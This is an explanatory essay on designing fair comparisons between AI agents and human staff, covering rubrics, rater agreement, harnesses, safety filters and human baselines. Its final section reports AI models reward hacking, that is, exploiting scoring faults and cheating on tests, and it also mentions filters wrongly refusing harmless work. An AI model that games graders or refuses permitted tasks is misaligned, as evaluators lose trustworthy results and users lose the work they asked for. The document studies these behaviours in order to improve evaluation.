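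The most useful part of the procedure is how the maintainers test the rubric. The person who writes a task tries to get a passing mark with deliberately bad work, then submits a valid solution that differs from the expected one to see whether it fails. The same person also writes four solutions of different quality and checks that their scores fall in the right order. The retailer could test its own rubric this way in an afternoon by grading a charming reply that refunds the wrong amount and a blunt one that gets everything right.

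Cognition reports that its benchmark has 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, though this is the company's own claim. Rubrics still involve personal judgement, however carefully they are checked. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of longer warnings through it and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the solution fails because the two parts could end up in different places if someone later changed the function. That concern is reasonable, but another maintainer might have merged the change and mentioned the problem in a comment.

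### Blind comparison by experts

Experts can often recognise better work without being able to list in advance everything that makes it better. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave experts in each occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled results to rank. A first comparison took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at typical wages, about a quarter of the cost of doing the task. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model across 220 tasks, which at $86 each would cost about $170,000 per model.

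Removing the labels did not make the work fully anonymous. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert with an opinion about one of these companies could have guessed whose work it was.

Results also varied with the file format. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on formats such as PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text. Different occupations use different formats, so the appearance of the work may not explain the whole difference. But when Patwardhan and colleagues used a prompt that told GPT-5 mostly to check its formatting, its win rate rose by 5 points.

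Whether presentation should affect the grade depends on the work. A consultant's client pays partly for clear slides. A retailer comparing refund decisions made by staff and by an AI agent can convert both sets of replies to plain text in a standard layout before anyone grades them, and assess presentation separately.

### What 71% agreement means

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the raw figure flatters the graders. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

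κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 0 when graders agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose every verdict is either "the AI's work is better" or "the person's work is better", each is equally common, and graders make their errors independently. Then the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.5, and an observed agreement of 0.71 gives a kappa of (0.71 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.42.

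The same assumptions give an estimate of how often one expert is right. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability *q*,

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71,

which makes *q* about 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), or about 92%.

These figures are probably too favourable, because none of the assumptions quite holds. GDPval's experts could also declare a tie, and Patwardhan and colleagues counted one expert's tie and another's win as half an agreement. Graders who chose between win, tie and loss at random would score 56% on that measure. Verdicts can also be unbalanced. If experts prefer a weak model's work only 20% of the time, chance alone produces 68% agreement, and 71% agreement then gives a kappa of just 0.09. Agreement on GDPval was highest for the weaker models.

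The most doubtful assumption is that graders make mistakes independently. Two accountants may agree because both liked a spreadsheet's neat layout and missed the same wrong total, and asking a third with the same habits may not help. There also isn't always a right answer, since two pieces of work can be equally good in different ways. When experts rated how bad GPT-5's answers were in comparisons it had lost to a person, they put GPT-5's answer ahead in 23% of the ratings.

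The retailer can have two employees grade the same cases without conferring, then calculate kappa separately for simple refunds, partial or late refunds, and disputes. Low agreement on disputes may mean the policy is ambiguous. If so, the retailer should clarify the criterion and have the cases graded again before blaming the graders or the agent.

### How supervisors compare

Supervisors rating human employees do not agree much more than GDPval's graders do. *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined many earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee. Under the simplified assumptions above, kappa equals the correlation between two graders' verdicts, so the corresponding figure for GDPval is 0.42.

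In *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) examined why performance ratings vary, using two sets of more than 2,000 managers who were each rated by bosses, colleagues, subordinates and themselves. The individual rater's habits, such as general leniency, accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings, while the manager's performance accounted for about a quarter or less.

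The comparison is loose, because supervisors watch different parts of an employee's work over many months, while GDPval's experts all saw the same files. That should have made it easier for the experts to agree, although choosing between two good pieces of work is hard. Either way, the staff's past appraisals are a poor standard for judging the refund agent. The retailer can address this by showing the same reply to as many graders as it can afford, which is seldom possible with employees' work.

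### Models as judges

Because experts are expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader that runs on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, 5 points less often than they agreed with each other. The gap in accuracy is probably wider than 5 points. If an expert is right 82% of the time and the grader's errors are independent of the expert's, 66% agreement means the grader is right about 75% of the time. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access.

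Random errors would matter less than a bias towards one side. The grader agreed with experts less often when it assessed work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The lower agreement is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because it does not show whether the grader's errors favoured those models. Experts also agreed less with each other about strong models' work.

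Model judges can favour long answers too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) padded 23 answers by rewording points they already contained. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model wrongly preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9%. Those judges are several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the experiment is easy to repeat.

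More recent evidence shows that grading programs can also reward length. Zhu and colleagues found τ-bench tasks where the program looks for the right text anywhere in the reply, so an agent can pass by printing the entire database. They also found that a model judge in WebArena, a test of using websites, accepted an empty reply on tasks that had no answer.

A retailer comparing suppliers should use a judge from a company whose models aren't being compared, and have staff regrade a random sample of each supplier's results. A judge that is wrong 15% of the time for every supplier makes the ranking less clear, but one whose mistakes favour a single supplier can reverse it. Averaging the agreement between the judge and staff across all suppliers would hide this bias.

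### Weights are value judgements

Even accurate marks do not settle which system is better if each scores higher on different criteria. Suppose two refund agents receive these marks out of 10.

| | Accuracy | Tone | Speed | Total with weights 70/15/15 | Total with weights 50/25/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 6 | 6 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Agent B | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

Agent A wins if accuracy has 70% of the weight, and agent B wins if it has 50%. If *w* is the weight on accuracy and the other two criteria share the rest equally, A's total is 6 + 3*w* and B's is 9 − 2*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 60%.

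Further testing can't show which weights are right. A retailer that loses a lot of money through wrong payments may prefer A, and one whose customers leave because of slow, curt replies may prefer B. Estimates of what each kind of error costs can inform the choice, but someone still has to decide how much a customer's irritation matters.

A manager who sees the marks before setting the weights can choose weights that produce the winner they want. The retailer should set the weights before the test and record who chose them and why. The heads of finance and customer service might do this together, after consulting the refund staff. Publishing the 60% crossover along with the totals would let readers with different priorities see whether the result still holds.

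### Partial credit and absolute limits

Weighted totals give partial credit. The alternative is to pass a piece of work only if it meets every criterion, as APEX-Agents does. This makes sense when one fault makes the work useless, but the result depends heavily on the number of criteria in the rubric. A system that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently, passes 60% of tasks with ten criteria and 36% with twenty.

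An all-or-nothing mark can also hide work that is useful to an employer with someone available to finish it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff reviewed 15 repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged none of them ready to merge. Four had passed the projects' tests, and the reviewers estimated that these needed another 26 minutes of work on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a typical repair from scratch.

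Partial credit has the opposite weakness, because it can give a high score to failed work. A refund agent that finds the right order, cites the right rule and writes a kind message but pays the wrong customer still meets three of four criteria.

FrontierCode combines the two approaches. Its maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. A solution that passes them all earns weighted partial credit on the remaining criteria. Cognition reports both the share of solutions that pass every blocker and the average score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts only the average score, which readers could easily mistake for the share of acceptable solutions.

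The retailer will have its own blockers, such as revealing one customer's details to another or sending a refund to a stranger's account. The grading program should check for changes unrelated to the request, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, because checking the right customer's payment will not reveal a second payment to someone else. The list of blockers should stay short, since each one lets a possibly debatable judgement cancel everything else.

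Scoring zero on a case with a privacy breach stops good manners from offsetting the breach within that case, but high scores on other cases can still offset it. If the agent exposed customers' details in 2 cases out of 200 and handled the rest perfectly, it would still score 99%. For the most serious failures, the retailer needs a rule for the whole test, such as not deploying the agent after any confirmed breach until the supplier has found and fixed the cause.

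## Giving the systems and people compared equal conditions

A model's scores on the same tasks can vary widely with the software around it and the time, money and tools it has. People's results also depend on their working conditions. Before the retailer compares two refund agents, or compares an agent with its staff, it has to decide which conditions to equalise and record any it can't equalise.

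### Conditions that change a score

At least seven conditions can change a score while the model stays the same. Several of the examples below come from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI assistants on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner party. It ran 12 models in five harnesses. Each model tried every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model deliberates. One pairing of model and harness was missing, which left 53,100 runs. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion.

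| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Harness | GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of ShellBench attempts in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% at its lowest setting and 48.9% at its highest |
| Number of attempts | On average, systems passed 44.4% of single attempts but passed at least once in three tries on 61.2% of tasks |
| Time and money | The Remote Labor Index allowed agents one hour per project at first and up to 24 hours later |
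| Tools | Photoshop does not run on the Linux computers in that test, so agents had to use a weaker substitute |
| Web access | Some of the index's finished projects are online, so its designers block the pages they know about |
| Safety filters | Leaving out three fields where filters intervened moves GPT-6 Astra from third place to first on GDPx, a test of expert work |

Effort settings have no common unit. Koc and colleagues treat them as comparable only within a model, because "high" may mean much more work for one model than for another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI systems, found that GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum. More effort does not always help. Eleven of the ShellBench models scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest, but Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. An evaluator can avoid the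 problem by setting one limit on cost or time per task and letting each supplier choose the effort level.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the work. Three tries are useful to a programmer who can run each version and keep the one that works. The refund agent pays the customer once, so the retailer should score single attempts.

### Same setup or best setup

There are two defensible rules for comparing AI systems. Under the same-setup rule, every model runs in one harness with the same tools, limits and instructions. Under the best-setup rule, each supplier submits the configuration in which its system works best, within common limits on cost, time and permissions.

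The same-setup rule suits research into how much models differ, and retailers that already have a harness and want to choose a model to put in it. The best-setup rule suits a choice between finished products, since the retailer would be buying the supplier's harness along with the model. The best-setup rule needs the common limits because otherwise a supplier could win by spending $50 to handle a $20 refund. The retailer should also check that it can buy the exact configuration it tests, at the price used in the comparison.

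The choice of rule can decide the winner. These are the ShellBench pass rates for two of the leading models:

| Basis of comparison | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both in Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% |
| Both in Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% |
| Each in its maker's harness (Codex and Claude Code) | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Each in its highest-scoring harness (Pi and Hermes) | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Two evaluators could apply the same-setup rule and reach opposite conclusions because one chose Pi and the other chose Claude Code. A common harness is neutral only if it suits each model equally well. The last row also slightly overstates both models' performance, since the highest of five results is partly luck. A supplier should choose its setup on practice cases and then run it on new ones.

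Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, an adaptation of OpenAI's benchmark of office work, runs models in the same harness, Stirrup, which has a command line and a web browser. The company's Coding Agent Index instead tests models in their makers' harnesses. On that index, GPT-6 Astra in Codex tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at 62 points.

The original GDPval did not clearly follow either rule. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI ran its own models with web search and a tool for executing code, but tested Claude through Anthropic's public website. It gave no details about how it tested Gemini or Grok. Testing products as ordinary customers use them is reasonable, but readers can't tell how much of the difference between two companies' scores came from the models.

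Developers' announcements raise the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well systems handle unfamiliar environments. Before comparing that score with a rival's, a reader needs to know the harness, effort level and safety filters used for each. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary on the launch, warns that because these settings differ, companies' comparison tables are much less like for like than they look.

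### Whether the model or the harness matters more

Koc and colleagues compared the influence of the model with that of the harness by splitting each score into parts. If *s*ₘₕ is the pass rate of model *m* in harness *h*, then

*s*ₘₕ = *μ* + *a*ₘ + *b*ₕ + *r*ₘₕ,

where *μ* is the average over all combinations, *a*ₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, *b*ₕ is the same for the harness, and *r*ₘₕ is whatever remains. The overall average was 44.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average was 16.7 points higher and Claude Code's was 1.8 points lower, so the sum predicts 59.6% for Sol in Claude Code. It actually scored 53.2%, which leaves a remainder of −6.4 points. The remainder includes chance, but a large one suggests that a model and a harness suit each other unusually well or badly.

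Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, differences between harnesses for 0.36%, and the remainder for 4.0%. Including weak models makes the model's share larger, and average scores here ranged from 18.8% for GPT-6 Luna to 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The harness mattered more among the top five models, where it accounted for 16.5% of the variation and the model for 65.6%.

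Buyers usually choose among strong models. The top three models' average scores were within 1.1 points of each other, while moving one of the top five models from its worst harness to its best typically changed its score by about 10 points. A retailer choosing among those top three models may therefore gain more from testing harnesses than from comparing the models further.

Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, and several co-authors maintain it. OpenClaw came first, but only a hundredth of a percentage point ahead of Pi. The harness ranking also depended on the criteria. Many tasks required the agent to name the files it had used, and agents in some harnesses often left this out. When the researchers removed the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. GPT-6.1 Sol graded most of the tasks as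 well as competing in them, so the order of the three leading models deserves little confidence, though the large gap between strong and weak models is much more reliable.

### Under-elicitation

A test under-elicits a system when its setup keeps the score below the system's real ability. The early Remote Labor Index runs probably did this, because they had a one-hour limit and lacked suitable software. Brand and Burnham report that some projects also needed files in the formats of professional design programs that do not run on Linux. They also describe another version of the setup, in which agents worked through a command line and relied on a separate model, Veo 3 Preview, to make videos. Veo had trouble showing text correctly, so an agent's video could fail because of a fault in a tool it had been given.

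Scores stayed low after the designers improved the setup, so the setup was probably not the main obstacle. An evaluator can test for under-elicitation similarly, by relaxing one condition at a time and seeing whether the score changes. The evaluator can also check the run records. If a third of the refund agent's failures end with a timed-out database query, the retailer should repair the connection before drawing conclusions about the agent.

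The cause of a poor result is sometimes unclear even with good records. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on its version of GDPval than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did better on most other tests. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. It may stop too early on this kind of work, which would be a real weakness. Or it may need an instruction to check its work, which the common setup did not include. Running it again with such an instruction would help separate the two explanations.

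A test can also give an AI system better conditions than it will have in use. A supplier might demonstrate its refund agent at the highest effort setting, then sell it at a price that covers only the low setting. The retailer would then see a level of performance that its customers will never get.

### Safety filters and GDPx

The filters developers put around their models to block dangerous requests can also stop legitimate work. GDPx, a test the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, shows how much this can affect a ranking. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and cybersecurity. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. Each task has an eight-hour limit, and models run in their makers' harnesses where possible.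 Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the score is the single-attempt pass rate, measured over three tries, with every field weighted equally.

The tasks are hard partly because agents must find the information they need. In one set, about a fund buying most of a snack company, the agent has to search roughly 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 12%, and cost an average of $51.41 per task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% at $16.29 per task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% at $53.99. The systems had the same time limit but spent very different amounts, so a cap of $20 per task might well have put Gemini 4 Carbon first.

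SemiAnalysis concluded that safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits). Without those three fields, Astra comes first. With all 11 fields weighted equally, Opus led Astra by an average of 2.4 points per field, or about 26 points in total. For Astra to lead on the remaining eight, Opus must have outscored it by more than 26 points in total across the three excluded fields, an average of about 9 points in each.

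Filters are a plausible reason for a difference that large, but removing whole fields also removes any difference in skill from the comparison, and Opus may be better at some of that work. Keeping the fields and counting the tasks on which a filter intervened would be more informative, as would running the same model with and without its filters. SemiAnalysis similarly attributes Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters, and that explanation would need the same check.

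Published comparisons do not always make filter settings obvious. Futurum Group criticises a comparison that disclosed only in a footnote that it used Mythos, which runs with fewer filters than Fable, also from Anthropic. A buyer who can get only the more filtered version needs a score for that version.

### Whether a refusal is a failure

There is a good case for counting refusals as failures. An employer who asks for a report and gets a refusal has no report, whatever the reason. The filters come with the product, and most customers cannot turn them off. If refusals did not count, a supplier could improve its agent's score by having it decline every difficult task.

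The case against such a score is that it confuses what a system can do with what its maker allows. It also rewards suppliers for weakening their filters. Some customers may be able to get a less restricted version, so the result would not apply to them. Refusing is also sometimes right, as when a refund agent declines to tell a caller where another customer lives.

An evaluator can report separate scores for different kinds of error. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards, pairs each malicious request with a similar harmless one. It reports one score for the tendency to give harmful answers and another for wrongly refusing harmless requests. A model that refused every request would get the best possible score on the first measure and the worst possible on the second.

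For deployment decisions, evaluators should count a wrongful refusal as work not done and report it separately from work done badly. Suppose a customer wants to return a kitchen knife that arrived with a loose handle, and a filter mistakes the message for a threat. A member of staff then has to spend a few minutes handling the request. Paying the wrong customer could do the company far more harm. Treating both failures as the same would make a cautious agent look as bad as a careless one. To compare the abilities of the underlying models, the evaluator can report the success rate on tasks that no filter blocked, as long as the share of blocked tasks appears beside it.

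### Who the people were

Whether an AI system outperforms people depends heavily on which people it is compared with. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Readers need to know the system's conditions and the people's, including their experience, pay, time and tools, whether they could use AI, and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading.

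GDPval compared systems with highly experienced professionals, so a win means beating an expert. The Remote Labor Index used freelancers who each had at least 2,000 hours of work and $23,000 in earnings on Upwork. Clients had paid the freelancers about $600 per project on average, which gave them a strong reason to do the work properly. Brand and Burnham point out that the freelancers reported their own hours, although these hours matched their pay fairly well. The evidence about the quality of the human work is therefore better than the evidence about how long it took.

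Incentives affect how people perform on a test. Someone paid a flat fee per test case loses little by rushing. Refund staff who think the test will decide whether they keep their jobs may take far more care than usual, or may be too anxious to work well.

An AI system can be compared with an average worker, an expert, or a person using AI, depending on the purpose. Comparison with the average worker shows what the retailer would gain or lose by replacing typical work. Comparison with an expert shows how far the system is from the best work available, which matters most for disputes and other costly decisions. A person using AI is often the most realistic alternative to full automation. Patwardhan and colleagues also examined models working under human oversight, not only on their own. An agent might beat the average employee and still be a poor purchase if the same employee, using an AI system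 to draft replies, would beat the agent.

If staff already use an AI system in their work, forbidding it during the test would produce a baseline that doesn't reflect how they work now. But if a team using AI outperforms the AI worker being tested, part of the credit belongs to the AI they used, and the evaluator should report which system it was and what they used it for.

### Standards for both sides

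A standard that applies only to the machine can make it look worse than it is. If the retailer checks every decision by the refund agent against the policy but hears about staff errors only when customers complain, the staff will appear more accurate. METR avoided this by having maintainers review human repairs alongside the AI's. GDPx's top score of 12% does not establish that people would do better unless professionals work from the same files for the same eight hours and are marked the same way.

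A standard that applies only to people can hide an AI agent's faults. For example, staff may need a supervisor's approval for any refund over $100, while the agent in the test can issue refunds of any size without approval. Some of the agent's speed would then come from not waiting for approval. Unequal conditions can also favor staff, as when graders see the agent's first draft but a staff draft that a colleague has corrected.

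Identical conditions can still be unfair. When the retailer tests both sides on past disputes, neither can question the customer. That may hurt an experienced employee more than the AI, if much of her skill is knowing what to ask. The retailer could have someone play the customer, using only the facts in the file and answering both sides by text.

### A protocol for the refund agent

The retailer wants to know whether the agent would handle requests better than its current team. It can compare the two on the 200 past requests it sampled earlier and set the conditions before anyone sees a result.

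| Condition | Current team | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Employees on the normal rota, including newer ones | The version and settings the retailer would deploy |
| Cases | The 200 requests, shared out so that nobody gets a case they handled originally | The same 200 requests |
| Information | The policy, order records and messages as they stood at the time | The same |
| Tools and permissions | Their usual systems, including any AI they already use | The tools and payment limit it would have in service |
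| Time and cost | Normal pace during paid hours, with a record of minutes per case | A fixed limit on time and spending per case, with a record of both |
| Help | Referral to a supervisor, as usual | Referral to staff |
| Attempts | One | One |
| Grading | Unlabelled replies in plain text, with the same graders, criteria and blockers | The same |

Before the test, the retailer should tell the staff what it is for and let them object to the arrangements. It should also run the agent on a few practice cases to find faulty connections, then leave the settings alone. It should list referrals separately in the results for both sides, since passing every dispute to staff would make the agent look accurate. If the retailer plans to have the agent draft decisions for an employee to approve, it should test that arrangement too and include the time the employee spends checking.

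## Finding and preventing gaming of the test

Even when two systems take the same test under the same conditions, one can get a score that overstates its performance. Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in performance. A supplier can do this by tuning its agent to the test tasks, and an AI system can do it by satisfying the grader without doing the work. Neither requires bad intent. Measures of human work had the same problem long before AI, and economists and psychologists have explained much of why it happens.

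### How a reward shifts effort

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned checks. This mostly caught underpayments, because customers who received too much usually kept quiet. The company also set a standard for the number of claims paid within two days, which discouraged staff from querying unclear ones. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" A retailer that judged its AI refund agent by complaints and speed would risk the same result. Kerr blames such failures partly on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and partly on some parts of a job being much easier to see than others.

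Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it was supposed to monitor. In a Texarkana school program around 1970, contractors who were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test taught those pupils the answers to questions on it.

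Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a reward can distort work even when nobody cheats. In their model, an employee divides effort between duties. Let *t*₁ be the effort spent on a duty the employer can measure and *t*₂ the effort spent on one it can't. The employer observes *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error, and pays *αx* + *β*. The fixed part of the wage is *β*, and *α* is the strength of the reward. If *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what the effort costs the employee, he or she chooses the efforts that maximize

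*αt*₁ + *β* − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂).

At the best choice, a little more effort on the measured duty costs exactly what it earns, and a little more on the unmeasured duty costs nothing:

*C*₁ = *α* and *C*₂ = 0,

where the subscripts stand for derivatives. The employee still spends some effort on the unmeasured duty, because people do a certain amount of work without a special reward. If the two duties compete for the same time and attention, more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, so *C*₁₂ is positive. Differentiating the two conditions then gives

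d*t*₂/d*α* = −*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²).

The denominator is positive under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions about costs, so a stronger reward for the measured duty reduces effort on the unmeasured one.

Suppose that *C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 6*t*₁ − 6*t*₂, where the last two terms represent the satisfaction of doing the work. With no reward, the employee puts 4 units of effort into each duty. With *α* = 3, the employee puts 8 units into the measured duty and 2 into the unmeasured one. An employer who looks only at the measured duty will see effort double and think the reward has worked very well.

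The effect reverses if *C*₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on one duty makes the other easier. For example, reading a customer's message carefully probably helps with both the refund decision and the explanation. But Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when duties compete and the unmeasured one is essential, the best contract may offer no reward at all for measured performance. Their example is a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail.

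### Developers and trained models

The theory applies fairly well to developers. Their effort consists of engineers' time, computing power and training data, which are all limited, and their reward is the sales that follow a good score. If the retailer marks only the sum paid, a supplier has reason to work on sums and neglect explanations. The retailer can mark explanations too, even if graders agree less about them. It can also weaken the reward, for example by paying the supplier a flat monthly fee instead of a bonus for each correct payment.

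The analogy is looser for a trained model. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program or another grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score corresponds to the reward. Effort has no exact counterpart, but training is similarly limited, and developers have to divide it between kinds of task. Nothing corresponds to the fixed salary on which an employee still does some good work, because reinforcement learning can't proceed without a score. The timing also differs, because an employee responds to this year's bonus, whereas a finished model behaves on the retailer's test as it learned to in training, regardless of what the retailer does with the result.

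Recent results fit part of the theory. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker on work that requires judgment than on coding, where a program can check the answer. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. These results do not show that training on coding made models worse at judgment. Training on one may even help the other, and judgment may be harder to teach.

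### Training on the test

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the tasks or close copies of them, as apparently happened with SWE-bench Verified. Training on close copies is harder to judge, because practicing on similar work is also an ordinary way to learn a job.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on material similar to a test can help. It studied Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt sent to that model and could train on those prompts. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%.

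Singh and colleagues then trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data, with the same training budget. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other kinds of task. Arena, which runs the site, replied that ArenaHard has 500 prompts and uses a model as judge, so the experiment does not show that human voters would respond the same way. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But a correlation found among models in general may not hold for one trained on Arena data, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

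Training an agent on thousands of the retailer's old refund requests is useful because the agent will handle the same kinds of request at work. The supplier must leave the test cases out of the training data. Training becomes gaming when the agent learns things that help only on the test, such as the right answer to one particular dispute.

### Publishing the best of many tries

A developer can also test many versions of a system and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the three months before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 in the same period, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

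To see how much this could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena objected that the difference between the identical copies is statistical noise because their uncertainty ranges overlap. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between the two ratings still benefits from the noise.

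If equally good variants receive ratings with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation *s*, the highest rating will be too high by an average of about 0.56*s* for two variants, 1.5*s* for ten and 2*s* for 27. The identical copies had 95% ranges of about ±20 points, so *s* was about 10, and the best of 27 such copies would gain an average of about 20 points by luck. On the site's scale, a model with a 20-point lead would win about 53% of direct comparisons.

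The published estimates are further apart. Singh and colleagues say in one place that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another that it showed 50 points from 20 variants. Arena replied that these sizes depend on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because more votes mean smaller errors. Both sides have an interest in the result, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the site, and Arena was defending its own ranking.

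Arena also argues that the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. If the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena plans to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but the developer keeps any advantage that comes from choosing the variant whose style voters like best, which may not be the most useful one at work.

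Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that every developer may test variants, and that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Arena's first response disappointed Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, because it skipped the main problem, which is that a developer can still choose the variant with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and suggest limiting each developer to three variants at a time.

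The same thing can happen in a private test. Suppose a supplier tries ten configurations of its refund agent on a test of 200 requests, and each configuration would be right 80% of the time in the long run. The standard error of each score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is about 2.8 points. If the configurations' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 84% on average. Similar configurations tend to fail on the same requests, which would bring the best score closer to 80%.

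### Satisfying the grader without doing the work

An AI system is reward hacking when it exploits a fault in the scoring instead of completing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports increasingly clear cases in models from several developers. METR had already tried its tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks resistant to cheating. The models do not seem to have cheated because they misunderstood, since they could tell that users did not want this behavior and rejected it when METR asked them about it.

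More recent tests show large differences between models. After noticing agents taking such shortcuts on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built a separate test for them, CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. The security company Gray Swan found a similar spread across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Bulgarian news report, gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions.

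Opus 5.5's cheating rate is nearly three times as high on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often it would cheat on refund requests. The rates depend on how much opportunity to cheat each scenario offers. They are more useful as a warning about which models need closer checking.

Telling the system not to cheat is worth trying, but the evidence for it is mixed. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "do your own work" can sometimes help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a result in which reward hacking was more common, at 95% compared with 80%, when the system was asked to use methods the task's designer probably intended. MIRI campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI and had reason to pick striking cases. Even so, an instruction is no substitute for repairing the fault in the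 scoring. Agents' Last Exam, as described by Sun and colleagues, hides the reference answers from the agent and gives it only one folder for saving its work. The retailer should likewise keep the answer key and the grading program off any system that the refund agent can reach.

### Recognizing a test

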